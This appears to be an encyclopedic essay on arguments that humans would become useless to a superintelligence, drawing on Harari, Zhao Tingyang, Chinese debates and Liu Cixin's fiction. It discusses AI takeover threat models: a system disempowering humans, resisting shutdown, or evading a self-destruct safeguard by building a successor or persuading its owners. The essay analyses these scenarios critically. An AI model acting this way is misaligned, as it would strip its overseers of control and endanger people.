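# Arguments that humans would become useless to a superintelligence

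## What it would mean for humans to be useless

Some philosophers, novelists and AI researchers have argued that humans would become useless to a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. In the bleakest versions of the argument, people go extinct because machines that do everything better have no reason to leave room for them. In milder versions, people live on in comfort but nothing depends on them any more. The English literature on the argument is older than the Chinese literature, which grew quickly after 2016, and both languages have writers who oppose it.

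The argument concerns an *unaligned* superintelligence, meaning one whose goals do not include the good of humans. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) specifies in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that such a system assigns zero weight to human welfare. It may have any other goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The system has no reason to look after people for their own sake, so they can matter to it only through their *instrumental value*, their worth as a means to its goals. A typewriter, for example, had instrumental value to an office until the office bought computers. In this argument, humans are useless if they have no instrumental value to the superintelligence. Being useless in this sense does not make something harmful or worthless in itself. Hardly anyone thinks less of a newborn baby because it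 does nothing for anyone's projects.

Humans also need energy, land and materials to stay alive, and these are their *upkeep*. Once a superintelligence controls those resources and could use them for something else, human upkeep leaves it with less for that other use.

All of this assumes a machine with goals. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, disputes the common picture of AI as a tool that steadily improves until it is superintelligent. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, finds several breaks in that progression, including the change from tool to agent. That change matters here because people can be useless only to something that has purposes. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but it has no purposes that people could serve or fail to serve.

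### The argument and its gap

The argument runs as follows.

1. Machines surpass humans in every function.
2. A superintelligence keeps only what serves its goals.
3. Keeping humans costs something.
4. Therefore a superintelligence will not keep humans.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the best-known defence of the claim that machines will surpass people. In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) argues that organisms are algorithms, and that a calculator gives the same results whatever it is made of, so there is no reason to think that organic algorithms can do things that machines will never match. If he is right, no human skill is in principle beyond machines, but this doesn't show that machines will in fact overtake people at everything. The only support for that comes from forecasts. Thompson cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers,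 who gave machines a one-in-ten chance of beating people at all tasks by 2027 and an even chance of doing so by 2047. The Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa objects that the comparison assumes human abilities won't change. In *人工智能时代的人文主义*, Han (2019) argues that people who invent and improve AI also raise their own intellectual powers, and that from now on they will have to direct their own evolution deliberately.

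An unaligned superintelligence would, almost by definition, keep only what serves its goals. We can't infer from this what an aligned one would do. An aligned system might have the final goal of saving humans from harm, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, and would then preserve humanity because extinction is a harm. People could be useless to such a system and still be safe. Hardly anyone denies that keeping humans alive would take some resources. The dispute is over how much it would take compared with a superintelligence's other uses of resources.

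Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. To be worse than a machine at everything is not yet to contribute nothing. And "not keep" can mean two things, to stop providing for humans or to get rid of them; nobody keeps sparrows, and there are plenty of sparrows. A small inequality makes the gap visible. Let *b* stand for what humans contribute to the superintelligence's goals, *c* for their upkeep (including whatever else it could have done with the same land and energy), *h* for the harm or risk they pose to it, and *r* for the cost of removing them. An unaligned superintelligence gains by removing humans only if

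*c* + *h* − *b* > *r*.

The superiority of machines does not by itself make *b* zero. Even if *b* is zero, removing humans may be worse for a superintelligence than maintaining them and accepting the risk they pose.

Writers on this question address different parts of the argument. The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang argues that machines will surpass humans, though he expects people to survive without being needed. Several other Chinese writers deny that machines will surpass humans. The writer Zhang Xiaoyu supports the claim by comparing the price of human and machine thought, then looks for a reason why a superintelligence might spare humans anyway. In Liu Cixin's fiction, the strong keep what serves them, and humans appear as insects, livestock and paupers. The American AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue mainly that the matter and energy humans take up have other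 uses. Others dispute the unstated step from "surpassed" to "useless". The researcher Katja Grace doubts that humans would have as little to offer as ants. Economists point to comparative advantage, which can leave work for a party that is worse at everything. Thompson thinks human output would be worth taxing, and Elon Musk thinks humans would be interesting.

### Four claims behind one word

Harari's term "useless class" is about the labour market. It refers to people without "any economic, political or even artistic value", who are not merely unemployed but unemployable. He does not say that they will die. He thinks the technology that makes them useless will probably also make it feasible to feed and support them, and he worries about what will keep them occupied. He mentions extermination by AI separately in the extract and attributes the idea to Bostrom and others. In Xinhua's *AI may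 create massive 'useless people', says bestselling historian* (2017), he goes further and calls the fear of killer robots unwarranted, arguing that computers have no consciousness.

Humans could become useless to states and employers. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Homo Deus* (2017), Harari observes that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools and hospitals for the masses, because they needed soldiers and workers. He argues that a class with no military or economic use would lose its political power, and elites would lose their incentive to invest in it. The superintelligence argument is the same, with a machine in place of human rulers. But Harari is less worried about the Swedes, whose government would tax the big companies and pay everyone an income, than about the Bangladeshis, for whom no foreign government would do the same. The Swedes would be protected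 by a state that cares about them whether or not they work, while an unaligned superintelligence would not care about humans in this way.

Being useless to the AI itself is different from being useless in the economy. People could keep cutting one another's hair for money even if no superintelligence gained anything from it, and people whom no employer would hire might still be useful to a superintelligence as objects of study. The two claims become the same only if machines come to own the economy. Harari takes this possibility seriously, reasoning that since the law already lets corporations own property, it might one day let an algorithm own a transport empire.

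Humans might also be in the superintelligence's way. This claim usually rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and power and to protect itself. Humans want some of the same resources and might try to switch the superintelligence off, so it has a reason to disempower them. This reason has little to do with whether humans are useful. Useful people can still be obstacles, and more capable people are greater obstacles. To that extent the two fears conflict, because a humanity too weak to be useful would also be less of a threat, although it would still occupy land.

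*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this claim's assumption, typical of instrumental convergence scenarios, that the agent is a single optimizer with one overriding goal. Living things have many partial drives, any of which can take over when circumstances change, and language models get most of their values from the people whose writing they learned from. On this view, a superintelligence would keep many values because having many makes intelligence robust. The objection somewhat weakens the paperclip example, but it does not show that concern for humans would be among those values, and an agent with many goals can still want land for each of them.

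The remaining claim is that human life would lose its point. An essay in Prospect isolates this claim by supposing that the transition to full automation goes smoothly and harms nobody, and asking whether we should want to live in the result. That question would remain even if the superintelligence were aligned, and might become more pressing. The Shanghai journalist Liu Liyuan (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗*, had already separated the matter from physical danger by sorting public worries about AI into harm from misuse or defects, the loss of life's meaning as people hand their decisions to computers, and machines that turn on humans. One can accept some of these claims and reject others, as Xie (2025) does in the title *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*.

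### Ants, cattle, horses and pets

People who write about this subject compare humans to animals, but different animals illustrate different points. Most of us have no use for ants and spend nothing on them, yet they thrive wherever we haven't built. Construction can destroy their nests without the builders noticing. If humans stood to a superintelligence as ants stand to us, they would be useless to it, but most would survive as long as it left some land alone.

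Cattle, by contrast, are useful to humans. A farmer feeds, shelters and breeds them because their milk and meat are worth more than their fodder (*b* exceeds *c*), which is why there are so many cattle, even though their lives may well be worse than an ant's. The prediction that a superintelligence will find humans useless and therefore treat them as livestock contradicts itself, because livestock are kept for their usefulness. They are exploited, which happens to those who are useful and cannot bargain. Harari describes something like this in the Xinhua interview, when he says that most peasants served the needs of the new agricultural economy and lived worse than their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

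Horses are the closest comparison to Harari's useless class. They pulled ploughs and carts until engines did the job for less than the price of oats and stabling. Their owners then bred far fewer of them, although the horses could still pull as well as before. Because the owners made that decision, not the engines, the horse is a good comparison for workers whose employers buy machines and a looser one for a species facing a machine with its own aims.

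People keep house cats and zoo pandas, which do no work and cost a good deal to feed. They keep cats out of affection. If an owner loves a cat for its own sake, the owner is nothing like an unaligned superintelligence, which by definition loves nobody. Curiosity, which is much of the reason people keep zoos, is a more plausible motive for a superintelligence, since it might want to observe humans without caring how they fared. But a zoo needs only a few animals of each kind, so curiosity might give a superintelligence reason to keep only a few humans.

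### AlphaGo, Harari and the Shanghai panel

The game of Go brought these questions to a wide public in China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. An online version beat Chinese and Korean players sixty times in January 2017, and in May the program won all three of its games against China's leading player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), published in a Chinese science journal, described opinion on whether AI threatened humanity as polarized. Stephen Hawking had told a Beijing conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The website Zhishifenzi published his address as *霍金最新演讲* (2017).

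The Chinese edition of *Homo Deus* came out that January. By May it led the non-fiction list, Harari's earlier *Sapiens* was third, and the media were talking of "Harari fever", the historian Laura De Giorgi writes in *Leggere il futuro nella Cina di oggi*. China Daily's *Israeli scholar and best-selling author makes China debut* (2017) reported that some 1,500 people, many of them investors and entrepreneurs, bought expensive tickets to hear him in Beijing on 6 July. Accounts differ on how Chinese readers took the book's gloomy predictions. De Giorgi finds that the press played them down and dwelt instead on China's fitness to lead the world through the coming changes. The Marxist scholar Jiang Hongqun wrote in 2018 that the idea of a useless class had caused some alarm among the public and in universities, though he gives no figures. Both may be right, since De Giorgi relies mostly on newspapers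 and suspects that some anxiety lay behind the sales.

Two days after the Beijing talk, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao brought two scientists and two humanities scholars together before an audience of about 300. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, challenged AI experts' standard reassurance that new technology creates new jobs. He pointed out that they also say AI will be able to take over more than 90 per cent of all jobs, and asked whether that 90 per cent includes the new ones. In the transcript, Wenhui Bao's *人工智能* (2017), he then says that mass unemployment must destabilize society irreversibly, and that in the end AI may even destroy humanity. The neuroscientist Lin Longnian replied that either side might wipe out the other, with a 50 per cent chance each, but gave no basis for the number. Jiang's argument starts with people becoming useless in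 the job market and ends in ruin, but the ruin comes from social breakdown among idle and resentful people, not from a machine judging that humans are not worth keeping. He casts humans as the keepers instead, comparing AI to a tiger cub that people go on rearing because it is still too small to eat them.

When an engineer in the audience asked about Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones, the sociologist Yu Hai answered that Harari had contradicted himself (*Wenhui Bao*, 19 July 2017). If machines have intelligence without consciousness, Yu said, they cannot end humanity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this view a common misconception. Developers train AI systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, and a system can carry out a strategy against people whether or not it is conscious. This is also an objection to Harari's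 own remark about killer robots.

Chinese Marxists saw the idea of a useless class as a different challenge, because the *Communist Manifesto* had promised the future to the workers. Jiang Hongqun (2018), in *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗?*, replies that history will make the bourgeoisie useless, and that automation prepares the free time in which workers will develop their talents. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, accepts that workers are sinking into a useless class, but blames private ownership of the machines and prescribes public ownership. This is a serious answer to Harari on unemployment, but it depends on humans of one class or another owning the machines. If a superintelligence owned itself, it would have no more need of workers than of capitalists.

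## Zhao Tingyang: humans survive but are no longer needed

Zhao Tingyang is a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who developed a theory of world order that he calls *tianxia*, "all under heaven". He has also written about AI since 2018. He most fears a future in which people may survive, but machines meet all their needs. People would have nothing to do for one another and would no longer decide what happens to their species. Other Chinese writers, including the philosopher Li Chenyang, deny that humans would become obsolete.

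Zhao's 2018 essay separated near-term worries about AI from distant ones. Jeffrey Ding lists the near-term worries in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his newsletter of translations. They are unemployment, people's alienation from one another, AI weapons, and a paradox about self-driving cars. The distant worry was superintelligence, which Zhao saw as a threat to human existence. He developed the argument in a 2019 paper, in a chapter published in English in 2021 as *The Uncertain Gamble of Infinite Technological Progress*, and in a short 2022 book with the phrase "myth or elegy" in its title. Xuejian Zhou explains in a review of the book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, that the myth is the rise of a machine that upsets humanity's standing as a thinking subject, and the elegy is the crisis this causes for humans.

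### Two kinds of upgrade

In the 2021 chapter, Zhao distinguishes two ways a thing can improve. A technological upgrade makes it better at what it already does. An *existential upgrade* changes it into a higher kind of being. Zhao points out that many viruses, fish and reptiles have evolved to near perfection without becoming a higher kind of being. He classes today's AI as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a device that follows fixed rules step by step. An existential upgrade would turn it into a "super-Turing machine" with self-awareness and free will.

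Zhao doubts that any number of technological upgrades would add up to an existential one, and he argues by analogy with a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's proof constructs a statement of arithmetic that in effect refers to its own provability. Zhao thinks the system would never have produced such a statement by itself, and that Gödel had to force it to reflect. He concludes that a machine with preset rules will likewise never examine or change those rules unless scientists give it the ability to.

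The analogy is weak. Gödel added nothing to arithmetic, because his statement is an ordinary sentence about whole numbers, and a program that listed all such sentences would eventually reach it. Programs can also read and rewrite their own code. In a neural network, nobody writes most of the operating rules, because training adjusts many numbers until the results improve. Some rules do stay fixed in the hardware, but the laws that govern neurons are fixed too. If the analogy fails, Zhao's warning becomes more urgent, since a machine might then undergo an existential upgrade that nobody intended.

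Zhao also uses "existential upgrade" more broadly. As Yang presents it, an invention, whether a technology or an institution, brings about an existential upgrade if it opens up a new possible life and defines a new possible world. In this sense, AI could transform human existence without any machine becoming self-aware. Much of what Zhao says about people becoming unnecessary concerns this kind of change.

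### Whether the danger needs self-awareness

Zhao expects machines to become vastly more powerful than people but denies that this alone would endanger anyone. He observes that all machines surpass humans at what they are built for, which is why people build them. He calls AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, just an interesting robot. Even a robot that could do many kinds of work would, in his view, only be a new source of labour. He claims that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, so making such a machine more powerful does not make it more threatening.

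The claim about control is open to the same objection as Yu Hai's remark at the Shanghai panel, which is that a system can act against people without being conscious. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, state the usual worry in terms of capacities and goals alone. For example, a system that runs a power grid solely to keep the voltage steady might find that the surest way is to cut off the cities. If it is capable enough, it will treat the engineers who try to stop it as one more disturbance to correct. A February 2026 commentary in China Daily similarly warns that a superintelligence's capabilities could amplify even a small deviation from human values into a catastrophe.

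Michael Nielsen, in a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk, goes further and argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer. Even if it stayed under human control, it would make dangerous technologies easier to develop. Zhao has reason to agree, since he calls humans the most dangerous intelligent creatures on earth and counts AI weapons among his near-term worries. It is therefore odd that he treats a powerful machine in human hands as safe.

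Zhao's position looks better if self-awareness doesn't require an inner life. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) sees the danger in a machine's capacity to reflect on its own system and remake it with new rules, especially if it could invent a general-purpose language equal to human language. Zhou explains that such a language would let the machine reinterpret and redefine all its programs. A machine might do this without feeling anything, and people would still have good reason to worry, because it could remove the constraints they had set. But a machine that never revises its goals may be just as dangerous if its original goals leave humans out, as the grid system's do.

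Qin Zizhong, in *人工智能的心智及其限度*, objects that Zhao defines human self-awareness but neither shows how a machine could acquire it nor offers a test for whether one has. Qin proposes testing whether a system has a connected and transitive ordering of values, covering both the worth it assigns to itself and the worth it assigns to its goals.

Zhao gives a rough criterion in the 2021 chapter. He equates language ability with the capacity for self-awareness, and says we could recognize a machine as an aware, thinking species if it answered questions with the same level of thought as a human. He did not think any machine had done this. Chatbots now converse about almost anything, including themselves. Surveys mentioned in Lin Zuoquan's *人工意识* (2025) found that most experts still think chatbots are not conscious, while most of the public thinks they are. Fluent language is a poor sign of self-awareness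 if the experts are right. If the public is right, machines are already self-aware, and this has not by itself brought the mortal threat that Zhao describes.

### Computing and creating

Zhao thought in 2021 that humans were safe for now because machines computed but did not create. He used "creativity" to mean the ability to revise the rules, or invent new ones, when the existing rules fail. His test cases were paradoxes and infinity. He wrote that a Turing machine asked for the last decimal of pi will calculate forever, whereas a person sees that the task is hopeless and sets it aside. This is true of a program written only to compute digits, but today's chatbots, which also run on Turing machines in Zhao's sense, reply that pi has no last digit.

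Mathematics is a harder test. Zhao predicted that AI would one day answer questions about topology, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, but he classed this in advance as mere computation, arguing that humans had already contributed the thinking. That was fair for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. But the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, was still open. Humans had thought about it a great deal but had not produced a proof that a machine could look up. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

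Other results from 2026 make it harder to reply that people did the creative part. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, showing that at least one bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps no nontrivial closed subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the model found the argument,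 which constructs such an operator. The article also reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. The theorem is about infinity, one of the two subjects that Zhao had expected to defeat machines.

Zhao could answer that creativity means changing the rules, whereas even a surprising proof follows the rules of logic. But human proofs follow the same rules, so either most of the great mathematicians only computed, and creativity doesn't separate people from machines, or finding a proof is creative and machines can now do it. Zhao had also grouped creativity with self-awareness and free will, as capacities that nobody could yet give a machine because nobody understood them in humans. Machines have acquired at least one of these without that understanding, so the change into a higher kind of being, if it comes, may happen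 one capacity at a time and be hard to date.

### Work, company and being needed

Zhao is calm about unemployment because earlier technological revolutions destroyed jobs in production but created others in services and knowledge, and he thinks AI may do the same. Jiang Xiaoyuan asked the Shanghai panel whether machines will also take the new jobs. That question applies to Zhao's argument too, and it is more pressing if machines can do research.

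Zhao worries about the loss of labour as an experience. People have bodies, he writes, and their lives consist largely of labour, dealings with others, and entertainment. If AI takes over the first two, only entertainment remains, and life becomes monotonous. He imagines people spending their time on online diversions or racking their brains over the point of living. AI might end scarcity and poverty and still leave people unhappy with their contented lives.

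Zhao thinks it would be worse if people became redundant to one another. If a technical system supplied goods and every service, including care and advice, nobody would need anything from anyone else. He argues that people would then stop being important to one another and lose interest in one another. The meaning of life would disappear with that interest, because people built it up together over thousands of years and share it with one another.

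The argument depends on Zhao's account of what a human being is. He contrasts the Greek definition of humans as rational souls with a Confucian one, on which people are human through their relations. In his modern version, an organism counts as human in the full sense if and only if it recognizes others as human. Someone who has lost all interest in other people has therefore lost part of what makes them human, which is why Zhao calls the result dehumanized even though everyone in it is well fed.

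The system that causes all this does not have to be self-aware or unaligned, and one that did everything people asked would cause it fastest. People in this scenario are useless to each other. That is different from having no instrumental value to a superintelligence, and either could be true without the other.

The argument is weakest where it moves from not needing people to losing interest in them. If taps mended themselves, we would no longer need to phone a plumber, but we would still phone our sisters. Computers have played chess better than any human for about two decades, and people still play against one another and follow the human champions. Much of what friends do together gives them only what each could already get more efficiently elsewhere. People value one another partly for services, but in close relationships the services often matter because of who provides them.

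Zhao could make a better argument, that need brings people together in the first place. Neighbours who borrow tools get to know each other, and some become friends. If nobody ever had to ask for anything, fewer of these friendships would start. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun describe a trend of this kind in *社会生产的自动化及其后果* (2026), arguing that AI is pushing society towards human relations with pressure but without density. Whether full automation would reduce human contact this much is an empirical question, and Zhao offers no evidence on it.

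Machines may also come to provide companionship. In a podcast transcript from the Asia Society, a Chinese speaker predicts that within two or three years there will be AI companions that stay with their users for the long term, and expects people to turn to AI for comfort after a death. This supports Zhao in one respect, since humans would no longer be the only ones able to meet emotional needs. But mourners miss a particular person, whom a better listener does not replace, and this suggests that we value the people we love for more than the comfort they give us.

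Zhao writes that without labour humans lose value, and that this deprives their lives of meaning. He conflates the value a person has for others with the point a person finds in living. An amateur astronomer may find nights at the telescope well spent even if no observatory wants the observations. For many people, though, being needed is a large part of their motivation, as parents often discover when their children leave home. Wang and Zhang partly share Zhao's concern, and in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* they ask that AI development ensure that people keep their human uses.

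People could keep some of those uses on purpose, as friends still cook for each other in cities full of restaurants. But a person is needed only if others rely on them. If everyone else lets the system do the cooking, a person who would like to cook for others has no guests. Zhao makes the general point elsewhere in the chapter that individually reasonable choices do not add up to a reasonable choice for all. Applied to mutual need, this suggests that people could gradually become redundant even if most of them would rather not, although customs and shared institutions might prevent it.

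Zhao is also not sure that the comfortable future will arrive. Some goods, such as power and status, are worth having only because others lack them. He expects a privileged class to monopolize the technologies that lengthen life and raise intelligence, and to do so permanently, since its members would never die. The excluded majority might prefer to bring that class down even if both sides were destroyed. He writes that humanity could perish in such wars before any superintelligence could rule it.

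### A benevolent ruler

Zhao thinks that if a self-aware superintelligence appears, humans will have created their own overlord and will have to accept its rule. He contrasts this with the creation story, in which God could safely give humans free will because he remained infinitely more powerful than they were. Humans, he argues, are trying to give free will to something that will be more powerful than they are.

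Zhao says little about how such a ruler would regard people. He expects that it would put its own needs first and would probably delete any ethical code that humans had installed for their own benefit, as if the code were a virus. He also warns against giving it human desires and values, which he considers the source of human cruelty. In the 2021 chapter he concludes that humans would lose their "existential sovereignty" and their metaphysical value however it treated them. By existential sovereignty he seems to mean humanity's position as the being that decides what it is and what it will become. Even under a benevolent protector, humans would be "able to subsist but spiritually bereft". He does not argue in the chapter that the ruler would find humans useless and dispose of them. Zhou reports that in the 2022 book Zhao writes of "de-existence", a threat that the existence of AI poses to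 the existence of humans.

The loss of sovereignty doesn't depend on whether humans are useful. A ruler can need its subjects' labour and still rule them, as ancient emperors did. In the inequality set out earlier, *b*, the human contribution to the superintelligence's goals, could be arbitrarily large without making humans any more sovereign.

The republican tradition in political philosophy partly supports Zhao's view of how bad this loss would be. It holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could choose to be cruel at any time. Humans under a benevolent superintelligence would be in that position, with no prospect of escape. But people can be unfree and still have value, and nobody would say that the slave had none. Religious believers have long thought of themselves as subject to a being incomparably greater than they are, and many find the meaning of their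 lives in that, so losing the highest rank does not have to leave people spiritually bereft.

Yang takes up the religious comparison. He thinks "upgrade" implies too much continuity to describe superintelligence and prefers "existential leap", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith. People trust ordinary AI conditionally, as a tool that can go wrong, but they might have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Zhao would presumably see this as another description of the loss he fears, since people who must trust unconditionally have given up the power to decide.

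Zhao's own view also contains a tension. Much of the chapter attacks the modern idea of the "self-defined human", who owes nothing to nature, God or history and may choose what to be. He traces this idea from education through eugenics to its logical conclusion in gene editing and AI. He calls it the deification of humanity and blames it for the danger. Yet the sovereignty he mourns losing to a machine ruler looks very much like the sovereignty he condemns in modern humans. He could perhaps reconcile the two by rejecting the unlimited self-creation of individuals while defending humanity's collective control over its future. Defending collective control fits his appeal to *shengsheng*, an idea from the *Book of Changes* that he interprets as the continued flourishing of life and treats as the limit on everything humans make. But *shengsheng* concerns survival, so by itself it does not show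 what is wrong with a ruler that keeps humans alive and well.

### Energy, a detonator and a ban

Zhao's first minimum condition for humans and superintelligence to coexist is that they not compete for the means of survival. Both therefore need access to a nearly infinite supply of energy, for instance from highly efficient solar power or nuclear fusion. His scenario depends on this more than he acknowledges. Abundant energy would reduce the burden of supporting humans, giving an unaligned superintelligence that gains nothing from them less reason to remove them. Without abundance, his scenario would require a benevolent ruler, and he gives no reason to expect one. The American researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same competition and expect humans to lose it.

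"Nearly infinite" energy is still finite, however. If a superintelligence's energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would reach a million times its initial level after about 145 years, because 1.1 to the power of 145 is roughly a million. A supply of that size would then be fully used. On Earth the limit would come sooner, since almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A superintelligence with a modest goal might stop far short of any limit, but one with an open-ended goal would have no reason to. Humans also occupy land and contain and consume materials, and abundant energy does not create more land. Even a superintelligence that had all the energy it wanted might remove humans because they could switch it off.

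Zhao's second condition addresses control. He imagines a self-destruct program, the "Gödelian Program Detonator", that goes off if the AI tries to modify or delete its programming, including the detonator itself. The name comes from the idea that every system has a loophole it cannot close. Gödel's theorem concerns what formal systems can prove, so it does not support such a general claim, nor does it show that anyone can write code that a cleverer program could not disable. The AI might not have to touch the code if it could build a successor without a detonator or persuade its owners to remove the device.

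Zhao admits most of this. He calls the detonator a philosophical fancy and accepts that an AI able to reflect on itself might crack it. He also describes the opposite failure, in which a malfunctioning superintelligence insists on destroying itself after humans have come to rely on it completely. Civilization might then fall back to the time before modern technology. People would by then need the machine even if it did not need them, so any device for destroying it would threaten them as well.

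Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, writes that the proposer of a "Gödel bomb", apparently Zhao's device, has since abandoned the idea. Yang proposes that the superintelligence treat humans as ends, so that it shuts itself down when they order it to, without copying itself or talking them out of the order. Such a machine would be much safer, but Zhao's remark about the virus applies to it too. A superintelligence that could rewrite itself would have to want to keep the principle, and Yang's proposal assumes that it would.

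Because no safeguard is foolproof, Zhao concludes that the only sure protection is to prohibit all-purpose AI capable of self-reflection. He says humans can control AI only if its intelligence is flawed. He doesn't expect companies or states to hold back on their own, because each has so much to gain by going ahead, and he thinks ethics is too weak to stop them once capital, technology and power are combined. The ban would therefore need a global constitution and a political system able to enforce it. For Zhao, that system is *tianxia*, which would bring all countries inside one political unit, put minimizing mutual harm ahead of maximizing each party's gain, and count a change as an improvement only if everyone is better off.

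Zhao says humans do not yet have politics of this kind. If they did, inspectors would face the difficulty Qin raised, because they would have to recognize a self-reflective machine before they could forbid it. A limit on capability would be easier to check, since inspectors can measure what a system does, but Zhao has little reason to propose one as long as he holds that superior ability is harmless.

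## Liu Cixin's fiction: humans as insects, livestock and paupers

Zhao largely leaves open how a superior being would regard people, but many Chinese readers already have a picture from the novelist Liu Cixin. His novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which began as a magazine serial in 2006, describes Earth's contact with a far more advanced alien civilization, and Chinese writers on AI now borrow from it freely. The investment firm 纪源资本, in *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), likens future AI to the aliens' spying computers and to the smooth, almost indestructible probe that attacks Earth's fleet, though it concedes that neither is an AI. It also applies to AI the sequel's "dark forest" theory, in which civilizations may strike first because they cannot verify one another's intentions. Zhang Xiaoyu draws on the same theory.

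The same is true of the superior parties in the four works most relevant to uselessness. Three are aliens, and the fourth is a man who owns a planet.

### Bugs

The Trisolarans, the aliens in *The Three-Body Problem*, live on a planet with three suns, whose irregular motions keep destroying their civilization. They have sent a fleet to take Earth, and it will arrive in about four and a half centuries. They want a habitable planet and have no use for the people on it. Because human science might overtake theirs during the voyage, they send sophons, proton-sized computers that spoil the results of particle physics experiments. Then they send a message calling humans bugs.

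Two scientists despair and get drunk. A police officer, Shi Qiang, drives them out to fields swarming with locusts and asks whether the gap between humans and Trisolarans is wider than the one between locusts and humans. People have attacked locusts with poisons, natural enemies and many other methods, but locusts survive. The scientists realize that bugs have never been truly defeated.

In the inequality set out earlier, Shi argues that *r*, the effort needed to remove humans, is very high, and he leaves *b*, what humans contribute to the Trisolarans, at zero. Locusts survive because they are small, numerous and quick to breed, even though nobody wants them.

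The comparison with locusts is weak reassurance, because even locusts can be wiped out. In the 1870s, swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust, some estimated at the time to number in the trillions, stripped farms across the American West. By the early twentieth century the species was extinct. A widely accepted explanation is that settlers unintentionally wiped it out by ploughing and flooding the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Humans are also likely to be less resilient than locusts, because they are large, each eat a great deal and take some twenty years to raise a child. The animals that people have driven to extinction most easily were of this kind, like the moas of New Zealand, giant flightless birds that disappeared within a couple of centuries of the first settlers' arrival.

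The Trisolarans do not act as if they believed their own message that humans are insects. They sent the sophons to sabotage human science because they expected humans to become dangerous, and nobody would need to do that to insects. Their hostility therefore comes from *h*, the harm or risk that humans pose. The novel's humans are useless in that they have nothing the Trisolarans want, but this only explains why the Trisolarans don't spare them. The Trisolarans attack because humans live on the planet and might learn to defend it.

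### Livestock

In "Devourer" (2002), a ring-shaped ship big enough to enclose a planet travels between the stars, stripping worlds of their raw materials. Its envoy, a reptile several metres tall whom humans call Fangs, eats a European head of state at a reception and explains that he was testing the taste. He says humanity need not die out, because his people can raise humans on board for meat. The humans would live in luxury until their owners slaughtered them at sixty.

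These humans stay alive because they are useful as food, but that saves only the herd. The visitors also want the planet's materials, and they take them. By the end, the colony on the ship lives so comfortably that its members think of life on the old Earth as primitive. The last free humans stay behind on the ruined planet, preferring to die there and feed the ants so that life can begin again. They refuse to survive as someone else's property, much as Zhao objects to subsisting under a benevolent ruler.

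The humans' usefulness also makes them dangerous. Fangs requires them to move the Moon out of the ship's way with nuclear explosions. They accept the job but secretly plan to use the explosions to drive the Moon into the ship. The attack fails, but it badly damages the ship, which the humans could do only because the Devourer had trusted its livestock with the job.

Humans keep livestock for products such as meat, but it is hard to find anything a superintelligence would need humans to supply. Humans would be a poor source of energy, though films have used the idea. A human body gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food, so a machine would get more energy by burning the food, and more still by covering the fields with solar panels. Information is a more promising candidate, since language models learn from what people write. But once a machine has a text it can copy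 it forever, whereas a dairy farmer needs fresh milk every day. Humans would stay useful as a source of information only if they kept producing something new that the machine wanted and could not produce itself with fewer resources.

### A god who cannot pick out the good poems

Liu's *The Poetry Cloud*, published in 2003, is set after the events of "Devourer". Fangs, now called Big-tooth in the translation, brings a human poet named Yiyi before a being so advanced that it counts as a god. The god despises humans and is about to kill Yiyi when it becomes interested in the poems he is carrying. It reads a few and is again about to kill him, until he says that nobody can surpass the art of poetry. The god believes that technology can surpass anything. It makes itself a human body from Yiyi's genes and takes the name of the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai. To outdo him, it considers writing better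 poems, but chooses instead to write every possible poem, which would include the better ones.

The arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. The shortest common form of classical Chinese poem has four lines of five characters each. With a vocabulary of 3,000 characters, the number of ways to fill the twenty places is

3,000²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶⁹.

The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so even if the god used every one of them for storage, each atom would have to hold about three trillion poems. In the story, the god takes apart the Sun and most of the solar system, and hollows out the Earth. It resettles humans on the inside, where Yiyi can see the American continent overhead as the story opens.

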